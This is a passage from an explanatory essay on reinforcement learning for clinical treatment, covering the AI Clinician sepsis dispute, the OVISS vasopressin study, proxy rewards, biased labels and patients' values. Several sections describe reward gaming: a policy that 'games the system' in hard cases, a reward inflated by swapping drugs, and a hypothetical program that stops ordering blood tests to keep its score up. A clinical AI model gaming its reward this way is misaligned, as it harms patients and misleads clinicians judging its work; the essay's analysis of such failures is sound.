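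Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of this model, chose one by off-policy evaluation, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Those records did not include 90-day survival, so the researchers used death in hospital instead. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'. The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians gave them 17% of the time.

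These values are easier to judge as death rates. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion:

value ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

Here γ is the discount factor, T is the average number of steps and m is the death rate. The AI Clinician's discount factor was 0.99, and patients in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. If stays in the other hospitals were similar, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The program's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Komorowski and colleagues did not claim such a reduction, and they note that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed. Better doses of two familiar drugs are very unlikely to prevent nearly every death, so the 84.5 estimate is probably far too high.

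Komorowski and colleagues also found that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's advice, and rose as the doses diverged. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so this pattern can make almost any policy look good.

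### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug estimate counted only patients who had received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give.

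The reply explains the no-drug result, but the AI Clinician's estimated value could still come mostly from patients who were easy to treat. This can happen even when a policy recommends plenty of vasopressor, if those are the patients on whom it agrees with clinicians. In their evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues gave the recommended combination a probability of 99% and divided the remaining 1% among the other 24 combinations. If they divided it evenly, a single disagreement between the clinician and the policy made a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller. Patients with long and difficult stays have more chances for such a disagreement, and so more chances to count for very little in the estimate.

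Jeter and colleagues suggest that the program can "game the system" by choosing different treatments from clinicians in hard cases, where its advice is then not graded. The program could not have learned to do this directly, because it learned its policy from the estimated model of patients, without using the reweighted records. But Komorowski and colleagues used the reweighted records to pick one model out of 500, and that choice could have favoured a policy that happened to disagree with clinicians about the patients who died.

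Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period when mean arterial pressure was below 65. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one example proves little. They also found the example odd, because the patient's own clinicians had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours while barely changing the vasopressor dose.

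To defend their model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated patients under the clinicians' policy and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under ordinary care, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen under a policy that clinicians did not follow. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the program was far from ready to direct treatment and needed prospective testing.

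Three members of the AI Clinician team, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a short guide for readers of such studies. It suggests asking whether the program had all the information that influenced clinicians' decisions, how many patients actually informed the estimate, and whether the program would behave as intended on new patients. It concludes that learning from old records is most reliable for refining existing practice. This limits the main advantage of outcome-defined rewards, because the further a policy departs from common practice, the less the records show about whether it is better.

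### Vasopressin in septic shock

In septic shock, clinicians usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has identified the best time to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), a more recent study with a narrower question and more hospitals, used reinforcement learning to look for a rule. The researchers used the records of 14,453 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine. They developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 others from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. All the data came from existing records, so the rule did not guide any patient's treatment.

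For each hour, up to five days, the program decided whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined death in hospital with blood lactate, mean arterial pressure, the SOFA score for organ failure, and the norepinephrine dose. In the outside hospitals, its advice differed from practice mainly in how many patients should get the drug:

| | Clinicians | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
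| Median hours from the start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate at that point (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions matched the program's than when they differed (95% confidence interval, 9% to 27% lower). The odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function were 53% lower, but the odds of needing a ventilator did not differ.

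The link with survival was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave every part of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The records also lacked the source of infection and when clinicians brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it had a 46% association with both following the rule and survival. Prompt control of the infection might be such a factor.

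Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. The reward function subtracts 20 points for death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Leaving aside the other terms, a patient whose dose fell in 21 separate hours before death would finish with a positive total.

Earlier trials found that vasopressin reduces the amount of norepinephrine patients need. The program could therefore earn points by replacing one drug with the other, even if survival stayed the same, which might partly explain why it favored vasopressin. The researchers measured deaths separately from the reward, so this substitution would not explain the lower odds of death, but unrecorded differences between patients could. Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a reward in which the small terms can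 never exceed the penalty for death. Giving every term equal weight could not address this concern because it made death count for less.

The OVISS researchers also tested three simple rules for starting vasopressin, and found that all three were associated with higher odds of death than clinicians' decisions. But these rules started the drug late, for example at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 or a lactate above 4. Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 and 2 as fairer thresholds. They also consider the apparent benefit larger than earlier research suggests. In pooled randomised trials, the risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04).

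Some evidence supports starting vasopressin early. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* compares the current guideline threshold, a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50, with the VANISH trial. Patients in that trial started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 and less often needed kidney replacement. But the CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* overstates what OVISS can show. In the same article, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

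*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin, but reports no results. Hospitals in the trial start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The trial can show whether starting earlier is better on average, but it does not test the OVISS program's advice for individual patients. The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

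### Outcomes that leave something out

Proxy gaming means scoring well on a measure that stands in for a goal while serving the goal badly. It can happen simply because the measure omits something important.

Suppose a hospital gives its program 1 point for every patient who goes home within five days. Under a cautious policy, 70 of 100 similar patients go home in time, and 2 of the 100 die within 90 days. Under a hasty policy, 90 go home in time, and 5 die. The hasty policy scores 90 and the cautious one 70, so the program chooses the policy with three more deaths. The program is maximizing its reward correctly, but the reward gives no weight to what happens after discharge.

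The same problem can arise with real data. In the AI Clinician's Boston records, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. A reward for leaving hospital alive would therefore count about two in five of the 90-day deaths as successes. The 90-day measure includes those deaths, but it scores a full recovery the same as survival with severe disability. The OVISS researchers had no data on survivors' later mental or physical function.

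Rewards based on vital signs, like Smart Imitator's rules, can leave out survival. Jeter and colleagues wanted the AI Clinician to have short-term rewards for blood pressure, so it would learn what vasopressors do. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival, and cited trials of each. Gottesman and colleagues also warn in their guidelines that rewarding blood pressure alone could lead a program to give harmful amounts of vasopressor.

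### Errors in the data and in the forecast

A program can also recommend the wrong treatment even when its reward measures the right outcome. It chooses whichever treatment looks best in the records, and some treatments look best only because the records are incomplete or misleading.

Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that programs for recommending sepsis treatment tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records held almost no examples of leaving such patients untreated, so the programs had little data on how badly they would fare without treatment and recommended this over treatments with a known high death rate.

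Choosing the option with the highest estimated value makes such errors worse. Suppose all 25 dose combinations are equally good in some state, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 25 estimates will be about 20 points too high. The program will recommend that combination and predict a benefit that doesn't exist.

Gottesman and colleagues found exaggeration on this scale. With their discount factor of 0.95 and typical lengths of stay, a policy under which every patient survived would have a value of about 50. Using their model of how patients respond, they estimated a value of about 70 for the best policy, which would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in less than half the usual time. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers regrouped the same patient data into 100 states from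 different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

The way designers divide time into steps can also create false patterns. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure falls, who gets a vasopressor and recovers, all within one four-hour step. The data for that step may show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, and the program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

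A program that also orders tests could affect the data used to score it. Riachi and colleagues give the example of a program that stops suggesting blood tests because they might reveal a worsening infection and lower its reward. This would make the patient's record look better without improving the patient's health.

### Labels that reflect unequal care

Some measured outcomes depend on how well the health system has treated people in the past. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that chose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The program predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not recommend treatments, but its designers also had to choose a measurable stand-in for what they cared about.

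The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of patients above that score, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would rise to 46.5% if equally sick patients had the same chance of qualifying.

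The program already predicted costs well, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. When the researchers worked with its manufacturer to change the label from cost to a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

A treatment program could repeat the error if its reward counted low spending or few procedures as a good result. Patients who couldn't get a procedure would then look like patients who didn't need it. Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant differences in their program's recommendations by sex, race or age. That is reassuring, but the comparison can't show whether the groups had equal needs.

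### Combining, limiting and testing proxies

These problems don't justify ignoring outcomes. Designers can combine several measures, limit how far a policy may depart from clinical practice, and test the policy in a trial.

In the discharge example, the hospital could subtract points for each death within 90 days. The cautious policy would then score 70 minus two penalties, and the hasty one 90 minus five. The hasty policy would still score higher if the penalty were below about 6.7 points, so counting deaths helps only if the penalty is large enough. OVISS had the same difficulty with its 20-point penalty, and Murray and colleagues note that OVISS's designers had no empirical basis for the weights.

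Designers can also add short-term rewards that cancel out over time, like the blood pressure bonus described earlier. These speed up learning and leave survival as the goal. Riachi and colleagues point out that the short-term rewards in two earlier sepsis programs did not cancel out, so they could have changed the programs' recommendations.

Limiting the policy to treatments that clinicians often use guards against some errors in the data. In 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the treatment it recommended. Gottesman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a program can't find an excellent treatment that nobody has tried, but could help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". A limited policy can still correct a common mistake, but only if a minority of clinicians already avoid it.

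Trials are the strongest check on errors in the data and the forecast, because they measure what happens to patients who receive the recommended care. Comparisons on old records or simulated patients are less dependable. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that conclusions about a policy changed materially depending on how researchers tested it, such as whether treatment times were fixed or flexible. In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) ask whether programs that seem to beat clinicians on old records make better decisions or imitate flawed ones in a complicated way.

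But a trial can't correct a poor choice of outcome if it uses that outcome to define success. A trial of the hasty discharge policy would show a benefit if it measured only how many patients were home within five days.

### Choosing an outcome is a value judgement

The programs that Liu and colleagues reviewed had different goals. One was rewarded if patients were alive after 90 days, another if they left hospital alive, and a third was penalized for each extra hour on a ventilator. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients". Many patients would agree, but some would put comfort or a shorter stay first. Outcome data cannot be used to choose between these aims, because they measure what each treatment achieves but not how much each result is worth.

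The AI Clinician's designers excluded patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment, because decisions for these patients no longer aimed at survival. This was a sensible way to keep misleading cases out of the data, but a program rewarded only for survival has no way to identify when a new patient belongs in that group.

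## Patients' values and the choices clinicians make for them

A clinician may know whether a patient would rather live longer or suffer less, which survival data can't show, and may already have chosen treatment accordingly. If so, a reward inferred from clinicians' treatments might reflect patients' wishes as well as medical judgement, and a designer could use it without asking patients anything.

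### The agency view

On the *agency view*, a good clinician acts as the patient's agent, finding out what the patient cares about and choosing the treatment the patient would have chosen with the clinician's medical knowledge. Patients' values therefore shape the treatment record. This is partly true. Patients who refuse chemotherapy usually don't get it, and their refusals affect the records that IRL learns from.

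The inferred reward could override patients even if every clinician did exactly what each patient wanted. Suppose 100 patients are equally ill, and clinicians offer each of them a drug that prolongs life but causes constant nausea. Eighty accept it and 20 refuse. The noisy-choice model treats the 20 refusals as random mistakes by the clinicians, so a program that maximises the inferred reward recommends the drug to all 100 patients.

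An analyst could avoid this by including each patient's answer in the state. But the program would then need an answer from every new patient, which would defeat the purpose of learning patients' wishes from treatment alone.

Ordinary charts rarely contain such answers. A chart may show that a patient started chemotherapy, but not whether the doctor offered an alternative, whether the patient agreed or just went along, or whether the patient wrongly expected a cure. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports an automated search of 98,759 notes on patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The search flagged only 69 as likely to involve a decision that depended on the patient's preferences. Health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators wrote the notes, not physicians, and nobody has validated the search externally. The low count is therefore weak evidence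 about how often preferences mattered, but it suggests analysts will struggle to find patients' preferences in routine notes.

More thorough notes would help only up to a point. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, warn that documentation alone is not evidence that a patient took a meaningful part in a decision.

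Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, object to the agency view even when the clinician guesses correctly. They imagine a doctor who recommends a treatment without discussion and says, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years". The doctor is right about what suits the patient, and the patient has good reason to believe it. Muralidharan et al. still find this authoritarian, because the doctor hasn't explained how the treatment fits the patient's values. A program that uses an inferred reward has a weaker claim to trust than this doctor, because its reward is inferred from how clinicians treated other people.

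### Preference-sensitive decisions

A decision is *preference-sensitive* if there are at least two medically reasonable options and the best one depends on what the patient values. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of Hal and Sal, who have the same cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either of them six more months, with a lot of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and has nothing in particular to wait for. Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. Chemotherapy plausibly benefits Sal but not Hal. Yet their test results could be identical, and a program given only those results would recommend the same thing to both.

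McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, raised this concern about Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments by how long patients lived without the disease. This ranking put length of life first for everyone. McDougall worries that a fixed and hidden value judgement could bring back paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role. Doctors and patients might treat the top ranking as a medical fact and not notice that it depends on a goal the patient may not share.

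McDougall's alternative is *value-flexible* AI, which would take each patient's goals into account when ranking the options. Without this, doctor and patient could still treat the ranking as advice and choose something else, but for McDougall the patient's values would then come in too late, as a reaction to a list already ordered by somebody else's values.

Studies can test how much a fixed ranking sways patients. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring *value-congruence*, a concept from research on patient decision aids that describes the match between what patients choose and what they care about. If patients who see a survival-based ranking choose in line with their values as closely as other patients do, McDougall's worry is much weaker.

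An inferred reward is harder to inspect than Watson's goal. IBM's designers could state the criterion Watson used to rank treatments. IRL spreads the value judgements over weights that nobody chose, and some may reflect clinicians' mistakes.

### Two patients with the same risk

Diagnostic software can contain a hidden value judgement. Many programs estimate the probability of a disease and then recommend a procedure if it exceeds a built-in threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed disease but leads to more unnecessary procedures. Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding how bad each error is, and patients may disagree about that.

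Let p be the probability of cancer, M the cost to the patient of missing it, and U the cost of an unnecessary biopsy. Assume that a biopsy always finds the cancer if there is one. The expected cost of waiting is p × M, and the expected cost of a biopsy is (1 − p) × U. A biopsy is the better choice when:

p > U / (U + M)

Suppose two patients each have a 10% risk of cancer. For Ana, a missed cancer would be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so her threshold is 1/20, or 5%. For Ben, who had serious complications from an earlier biopsy, it would be only four times as bad, so his threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If U, the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, is set at 1 for each patient, the expected harm of waiting is 1.9 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, and the expected harm of a biopsy is 0.9 for both. Ana should have the biopsy and Ben should wait.

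A program with a built-in threshold of 8% would recommend a biopsy to both. IRL would have the same problem if it learned from clinicians who used 8% for everyone. It would infer that a missed cancer is 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which is too low for Ana and too high for Ben.

A designer could instead show the probability and let the doctor and patient choose the threshold, or ask patients how they weigh the two errors and calculate a personal threshold. Both options make more work for clinicians. The program would still need a default for patients who have no clear preference or don't want to state one, and choosing that default is a value judgement.

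### A boy who wants to be taller

More than one person can have a stake in a decision. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) describe a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a stimulation test, below the US cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 in many other countries. He has no known genetic cause for being short. A doctor could prescribe two years of daily hormone injections.

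The doctor might weigh the rare side effects against a likely gain of little or no height. The boy might think that even a chance of an extra 2 centimetres is worth the trouble. His parents, the insurer that would pay and the company that makes the drug may each have a different view. Part of the dispute is medical, since experts disagree about the cut-off. But the boy and the doctor could agree on every probability and still disagree about the injections, because they value the extra height differently.

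Yu, Healey and colleagues contrast this case with that of an 8-year-old boy who has a hormone peak below 2 and a mutation in the growth hormone gene. They consider treating him uncontroversial. A program could learn from clinicians' records how to treat the younger boy. For the older boy, the records would show whether similar boys were given growth hormone, but not whose view had prevailed.

They also gave the older boy's case to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and told it to answer as the doctor, the insurer or the parents. According to Basu, its assessments of risk and benefit differed with the role. The ability to change perspective is useful, but someone still has to decide which one the program should take.

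### Asking patients for numbers

Decision analysts have long tried to measure patients' values directly. They call the result a *utility*, a number for how good a state of health is, usually with death at 0 and full health at 1. In the simplest method, people rate a state on a scale, such as 1 to 10. This is easy to understand but, unlike most medical decisions, involves no risk.

In the *standard gamble*, a person chooses between living for a number of years in poor health and a gamble that gives the same number of years in full health with probability p, and death with probability 1 − p. The interviewer changes p until the person has no preference, and that p is the utility of the poor health state. Someone who is undecided at a 90% chance of full health gives the state a utility of 0.9.

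The *time trade-off* uses time instead of risk. Respondents judge how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in poor health. If the answer is eight, the utility is 8/10, or 0.8.

Yu, Healey and colleagues note that these methods are sensitive to framing and context, subject to bias and hard to use on a large scale. The two methods can also disagree. The standard gamble gives a higher utility when a person dreads any risk of immediate death and so demands a high p. The time trade-off gives a lower utility when a person cares little about the distant future and so readily gives up years at the end of life.

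The method used to measure a patient's utilities can change a decision. Suppose the same person gives living with a condition a utility of 0.96 in the standard gamble and 0.90 in the time trade-off. An operation would restore full health but has a 6% risk of death, so its expected utility is 0.94. The first answer favours living with the condition, and the second favours the operation.

Because individual interviews take time, researchers often survey a sample of the population and apply the average utilities to everyone. Averaging makes the estimates more stable, but it brings back the problem of Ana and Ben. Yu, Healey and colleagues point out that a group's utilities may not match those of any particular patient.

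### Where clinicians and patients differ

If clinicians and patients had the same priorities, it would matter less whose values the reward reflected. Researchers often compare the two groups' priorities with a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments whose features vary. The analysis estimates how much each feature matters using a version of the noisy-choice rule, much as IRL does. But the descriptions state each treatment's benefits and risks, so researchers are less likely than with IRL to mistake a false belief about a real drug for a preference.

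*Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment in China with 1,784 people who had type 2 diabetes and 168 physicians. Participants chose which drug to add when the usual first drug is no longer enough. Guidelines leave this choice fairly open for patients without certain heart or kidney problems.

Cost mattered most to patients, accounting for 31.6% of the total importance of the drugs' features, followed by blood sugar control at 15.6%. Physicians put the risk of dangerously low blood sugar first, at 22.9%, and heart protection second, at 21.9%. Patients' answers implied they would pay 277 yuan (about $39) a month for heart protection, compared with 864 yuan (about $121) in the physicians' answers. These amounts come from dividing the weight on heart protection by the weight on cost, which cancels β and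 so makes them comparable between the two groups.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that physicians overestimate what patients are willing to pay. According to their methods section, however, the physicians' figure was what they thought reasonable for patients to pay, not what they thought patients would be willing to pay. Either way, a reward with the physicians' weights would favour expensive drugs that many of these patients would not choose. The largest group of patients (31%) cared mainly about cost, and no group of physicians closely matched them.

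Other experiments have found gaps between patients and physicians over different features. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Patient versus physician preferences for lipid‐lowering drug therapy*, compared six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* that patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, then about how and how often they take the drug, while physicians ranked how and how often patients take it at the bottom. In *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, patients and physicians differed in how they weighed the risks of drugs that prevent strokes but cause bleeding. Patients treated a disabling stroke as 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, so they would accept two extra major bleeds, but not three,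 to prevent one disabling stroke.

The gap doesn't always run in the same direction. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, reviewed 37 studies. In the discrete choice experiments, patients tended to rank health benefits higher than physicians did, while physicians ranked side effects higher. Other studies asked how good or bad a result would have to be before someone accepted or gave up a treatment. Four of their findings show how much the gap varies:

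| Decision | What people had to state | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding major surgery for low rectal cancer | Highest acceptable chance of local regrowth within five years | 5% | 20% |
| Having surgery for endometrial cancer without vaginal radiotherapy | Highest acceptable chance of recurrence within five years | 10% | 2% |
| Adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for endometrial cancer | Smallest worthwhile gain in five-year survival | 5 points | 10 points |
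| Having chemotherapy for lung cancer, with five years to live otherwise | Shortest survival that would make it worthwhile | 5.9 years | 5.9 years |

Patients accepted more risk than physicians to avoid rectal surgery, but much less to avoid vaginal radiotherapy. For lung cancer, the two groups agreed. A designer therefore can't turn clinicians' values into patients' values with one general correction, such as giving side effects less weight.

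These are survey answers, and physicians may act differently with real patients. A physician who worries most about low blood sugar can still prescribe a cheaper drug when a patient asks for one. The surveys show that clinicians would often choose wrongly if they relied on their own priorities, but not how often they rely on them in practice.

### Telling a language model what the patient wants

If past treatment is a poor guide to patients' wishes, a program could instead take each patient's stated preferences as input. Basu tested whether four language models change their advice when given these preferences. The models, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer the newest.

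Each model gave advice on two cases, a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Basu either left out the patient's preferences or added one of 12 statements about them, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models also rated how aggressive their own advice was, from 1 to 5. Basu ran every combination once, for 104 trials in all.

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is 13% to 27% of the largest possible change of 4 points. The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, which contradicts its own index. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had predicted whether the advice should become more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1 moved in the predicted direction every time, GPT-5.2 and Claude 75% of the time, and Gemini 62.5%.

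When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 3.5 on average, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs at 2. A hospital that picks one of these models may therefore also be picking, perhaps unknowingly, a default attitude to treatment.

Basu interprets the small changes as a gap between acknowledging a patient's values and acting on them. That may be right, but some advice should hardly change. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same urgent test whatever they prefer, and no clinician judged how much the advice should have changed. Two cases, with one run of each combination, are too few to show how the models behave in general. The models also produced the ratings themselves, so the ratings may not reflect real differences in treatment.

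Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to give more weight to patients' preferences, using only the heart case. Of the two most successful, one had the model score each option against the patient's values, and the other had it disclose its own default values. Each raised the share of changes in the predicted direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four of the eight statements to five. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

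### Learning from patients as well as clinicians

Templin and colleagues observe that IRL on clinical records recovers a single objective, the provider's, and has no way to balance it against what patients say. Their own method, participatory-informed preference optimisation (PiPrO), combines two points of view:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The two scores come from two descriptions of the same case, one written for the community and one for physicians. The program learns α from feedback. At α = 1 only the community's view counts, and at α = 0 only the physicians'.

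They tested PiPrO on 10,000 simulated cases, where it predicted outcomes such as whether a patient would take their medication. Simulated community members gave feedback on every case, but some of their answers were randomly wrong. Simulated physicians gave feedback on only some cases and were biased towards predicting that patients would take the medication. α shifted towards the physicians' feedback as the community's became noisier, and towards the community's as the physicians became more biased. It stayed near 0.5 when both sources were poor.

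The learned α often did not give the most accurate predictions. Predictions were best with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, but when only one source was poor, the program tended to set α close to 0 or 1. Templin and colleagues present this as a trade-off between predicting the outcome well and winning people's approval.

Treating α as a measure of whose values should count is also hard to justify. The program gives a group less weight if its feedback is inconsistent, but people who are unsure or who express themselves poorly don't have a weaker claim to decide about their own treatment. PiPrO also uses the same α for every case, so it could not give Hal and Sal different advice by changing the balance. Templin and colleagues mention other methods that use questionnaires to estimate each patient's own trade-offs, such as between survival and quality of life.

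Another approach applies IRL to patients' decisions instead of clinicians'. *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye, 2024) used data from 1,026 courses of appointments at an immunology clinic in Brisbane. Some appointments were in person and others by video. At each step, the patient either attended or didn't, and maximum entropy IRL estimated a reward between −1 and 1 for each type of appointment.

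The reward was −0.76 for in-person appointments and −0.71 for video, a slight preference for video. Both numbers are negative, which Snoswell and colleagues take to mean that patients want to finish with the clinic soon. Patients who needed an interpreter preferred in-person appointments by 0.23. Patients who paid privately had the largest preference for video, 0.71, but there were only eight of them.

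These numbers probably don't measure what patients wanted, because the clinic, not the patients, decided whether an appointment would be in person or by video. The model also predicted that the odds of missing an appointment were 1.023 times as high by video as in person, which would be surprising if patients preferred video. The form of maximum entropy IRL that the researchers used may be part of the explanation. It has the bias that Gleave and Toyer describe, treating people as if they could influence chance outcomes, which here include the type of the next appointment.

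Patients' behaviour is ambiguous in the same way as clinicians' behaviour. Someone who misses a video appointment may dislike video, have a poor internet connection or be at work. An analyst who uses patients' own decisions doesn't have to infer their values from clinicians' choices, but still needs a correct account of what options the patients had and why they chose as they did.

### Changing preferences and patients who defer

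A defender of inferred rewards might reply that asking patients doesn't work well either. Their answers depend on how the question is worded and change over time, and some patients would rather leave the decision to the clinician. Inferring rewards from clinicians' past decisions at least averages out some of this variation.

Some preferences that seem unstable are conditional. Muralidharan and colleagues describe Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants chemotherapy so she can live to see her granddaughter's birth. She might change her mind if the side effects were severe or the treatment wouldn't give her enough time. Her priorities would stay the same, and a doctor who knew her reasons could predict the change.

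Other preferences do change. A patient who did not want six more months of suffering may accept them after learning that her daughter is pregnant. Value-flexible programs also have this problem, because a short questionnaire would miss such events and one long enough to cover them would be impractical. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that a program should instead state which values would justify its recommendation, so that the patient can say whether they apply. Alice could then object that the program had given no weight to her grandchild's birth.

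Changing preferences are therefore a reason to ask the patient again close to the decision. They do little to support using a reward inferred from other patients' treatment, which would not account for the daughter's pregnancy any better. The doctor may also have to help the patient work out what matters to them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls this the interpretative model of the doctor's role, as opposed to the informative model, in which the doctor supplies facts and the patient supplies values.

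Patients who want the clinician to decide are also expressing a preference, and a good clinician would respect it. But these patients are trusting a particular person who can examine them, ask questions and answer for the result. They may not accept the average judgement of clinicians who treated other patients, though a hospital could ask them whether they would.

Many patients in intensive care, where most of the IRL studies got their data, are too ill or heavily sedated to say what they want. Di Palma and colleagues hold that clinicians should ask the patient about a predicted preference when the patient can speak. When the patient can't, the paper turns to advance directives, earlier care planning and people who can decide on the patient's behalf. If none of these is available and treatment can't wait, clinicians have to rely on a general idea of what patients want, and an inferred reward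 might be a reasonable source for it. They would then need to revisit the decision once the patient wakes up or a relative arrives.

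## Disagreement among clinicians and the goals of hospitals and payers

A reward inferred from many clinicians can substitute for the preferences of a patient who hasn't stated any only if those clinicians broadly agree about what matters. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes this agreement, because it treats a hospital's records as the work of one expert. But the records mix the choices of clinicians who disagree, and who also work under rules and policies that payers and hospitals set for their own purposes.

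### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose ten clinicians each see ten similar patients for whom surgery is optional. Six clinicians always choose surgery because they prioritize a longer life, while the other four always decline it because they prioritize a quick recovery. Sixty of the 100 patients have the operation, so the odds of surgery are 1.5 to 1. Fitting the noisy-choice model with β = 1 gives a value difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

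The model treats the two groups as a single clinician who slightly prefers surgery and failed to choose it for the other 40 patients through random error. A program that maximises the inferred reward therefore recommends surgery to all 100. But the clinicians on the ward firmly disagree about which treatment is better, and neither group thinks the choice is close.

The mistake is easy to detect if the records show who made each decision. A clinician who chose surgery at random 60% of the time would have a 0.6% chance of choosing it for ten patients in a row and about a 0.01% chance of declining it for all ten. So if ten clinicians each always make the same choice, the single-expert model can be ruled out. If the records don't identify the clinicians, the mistake can't be detected from the 60–40 split.

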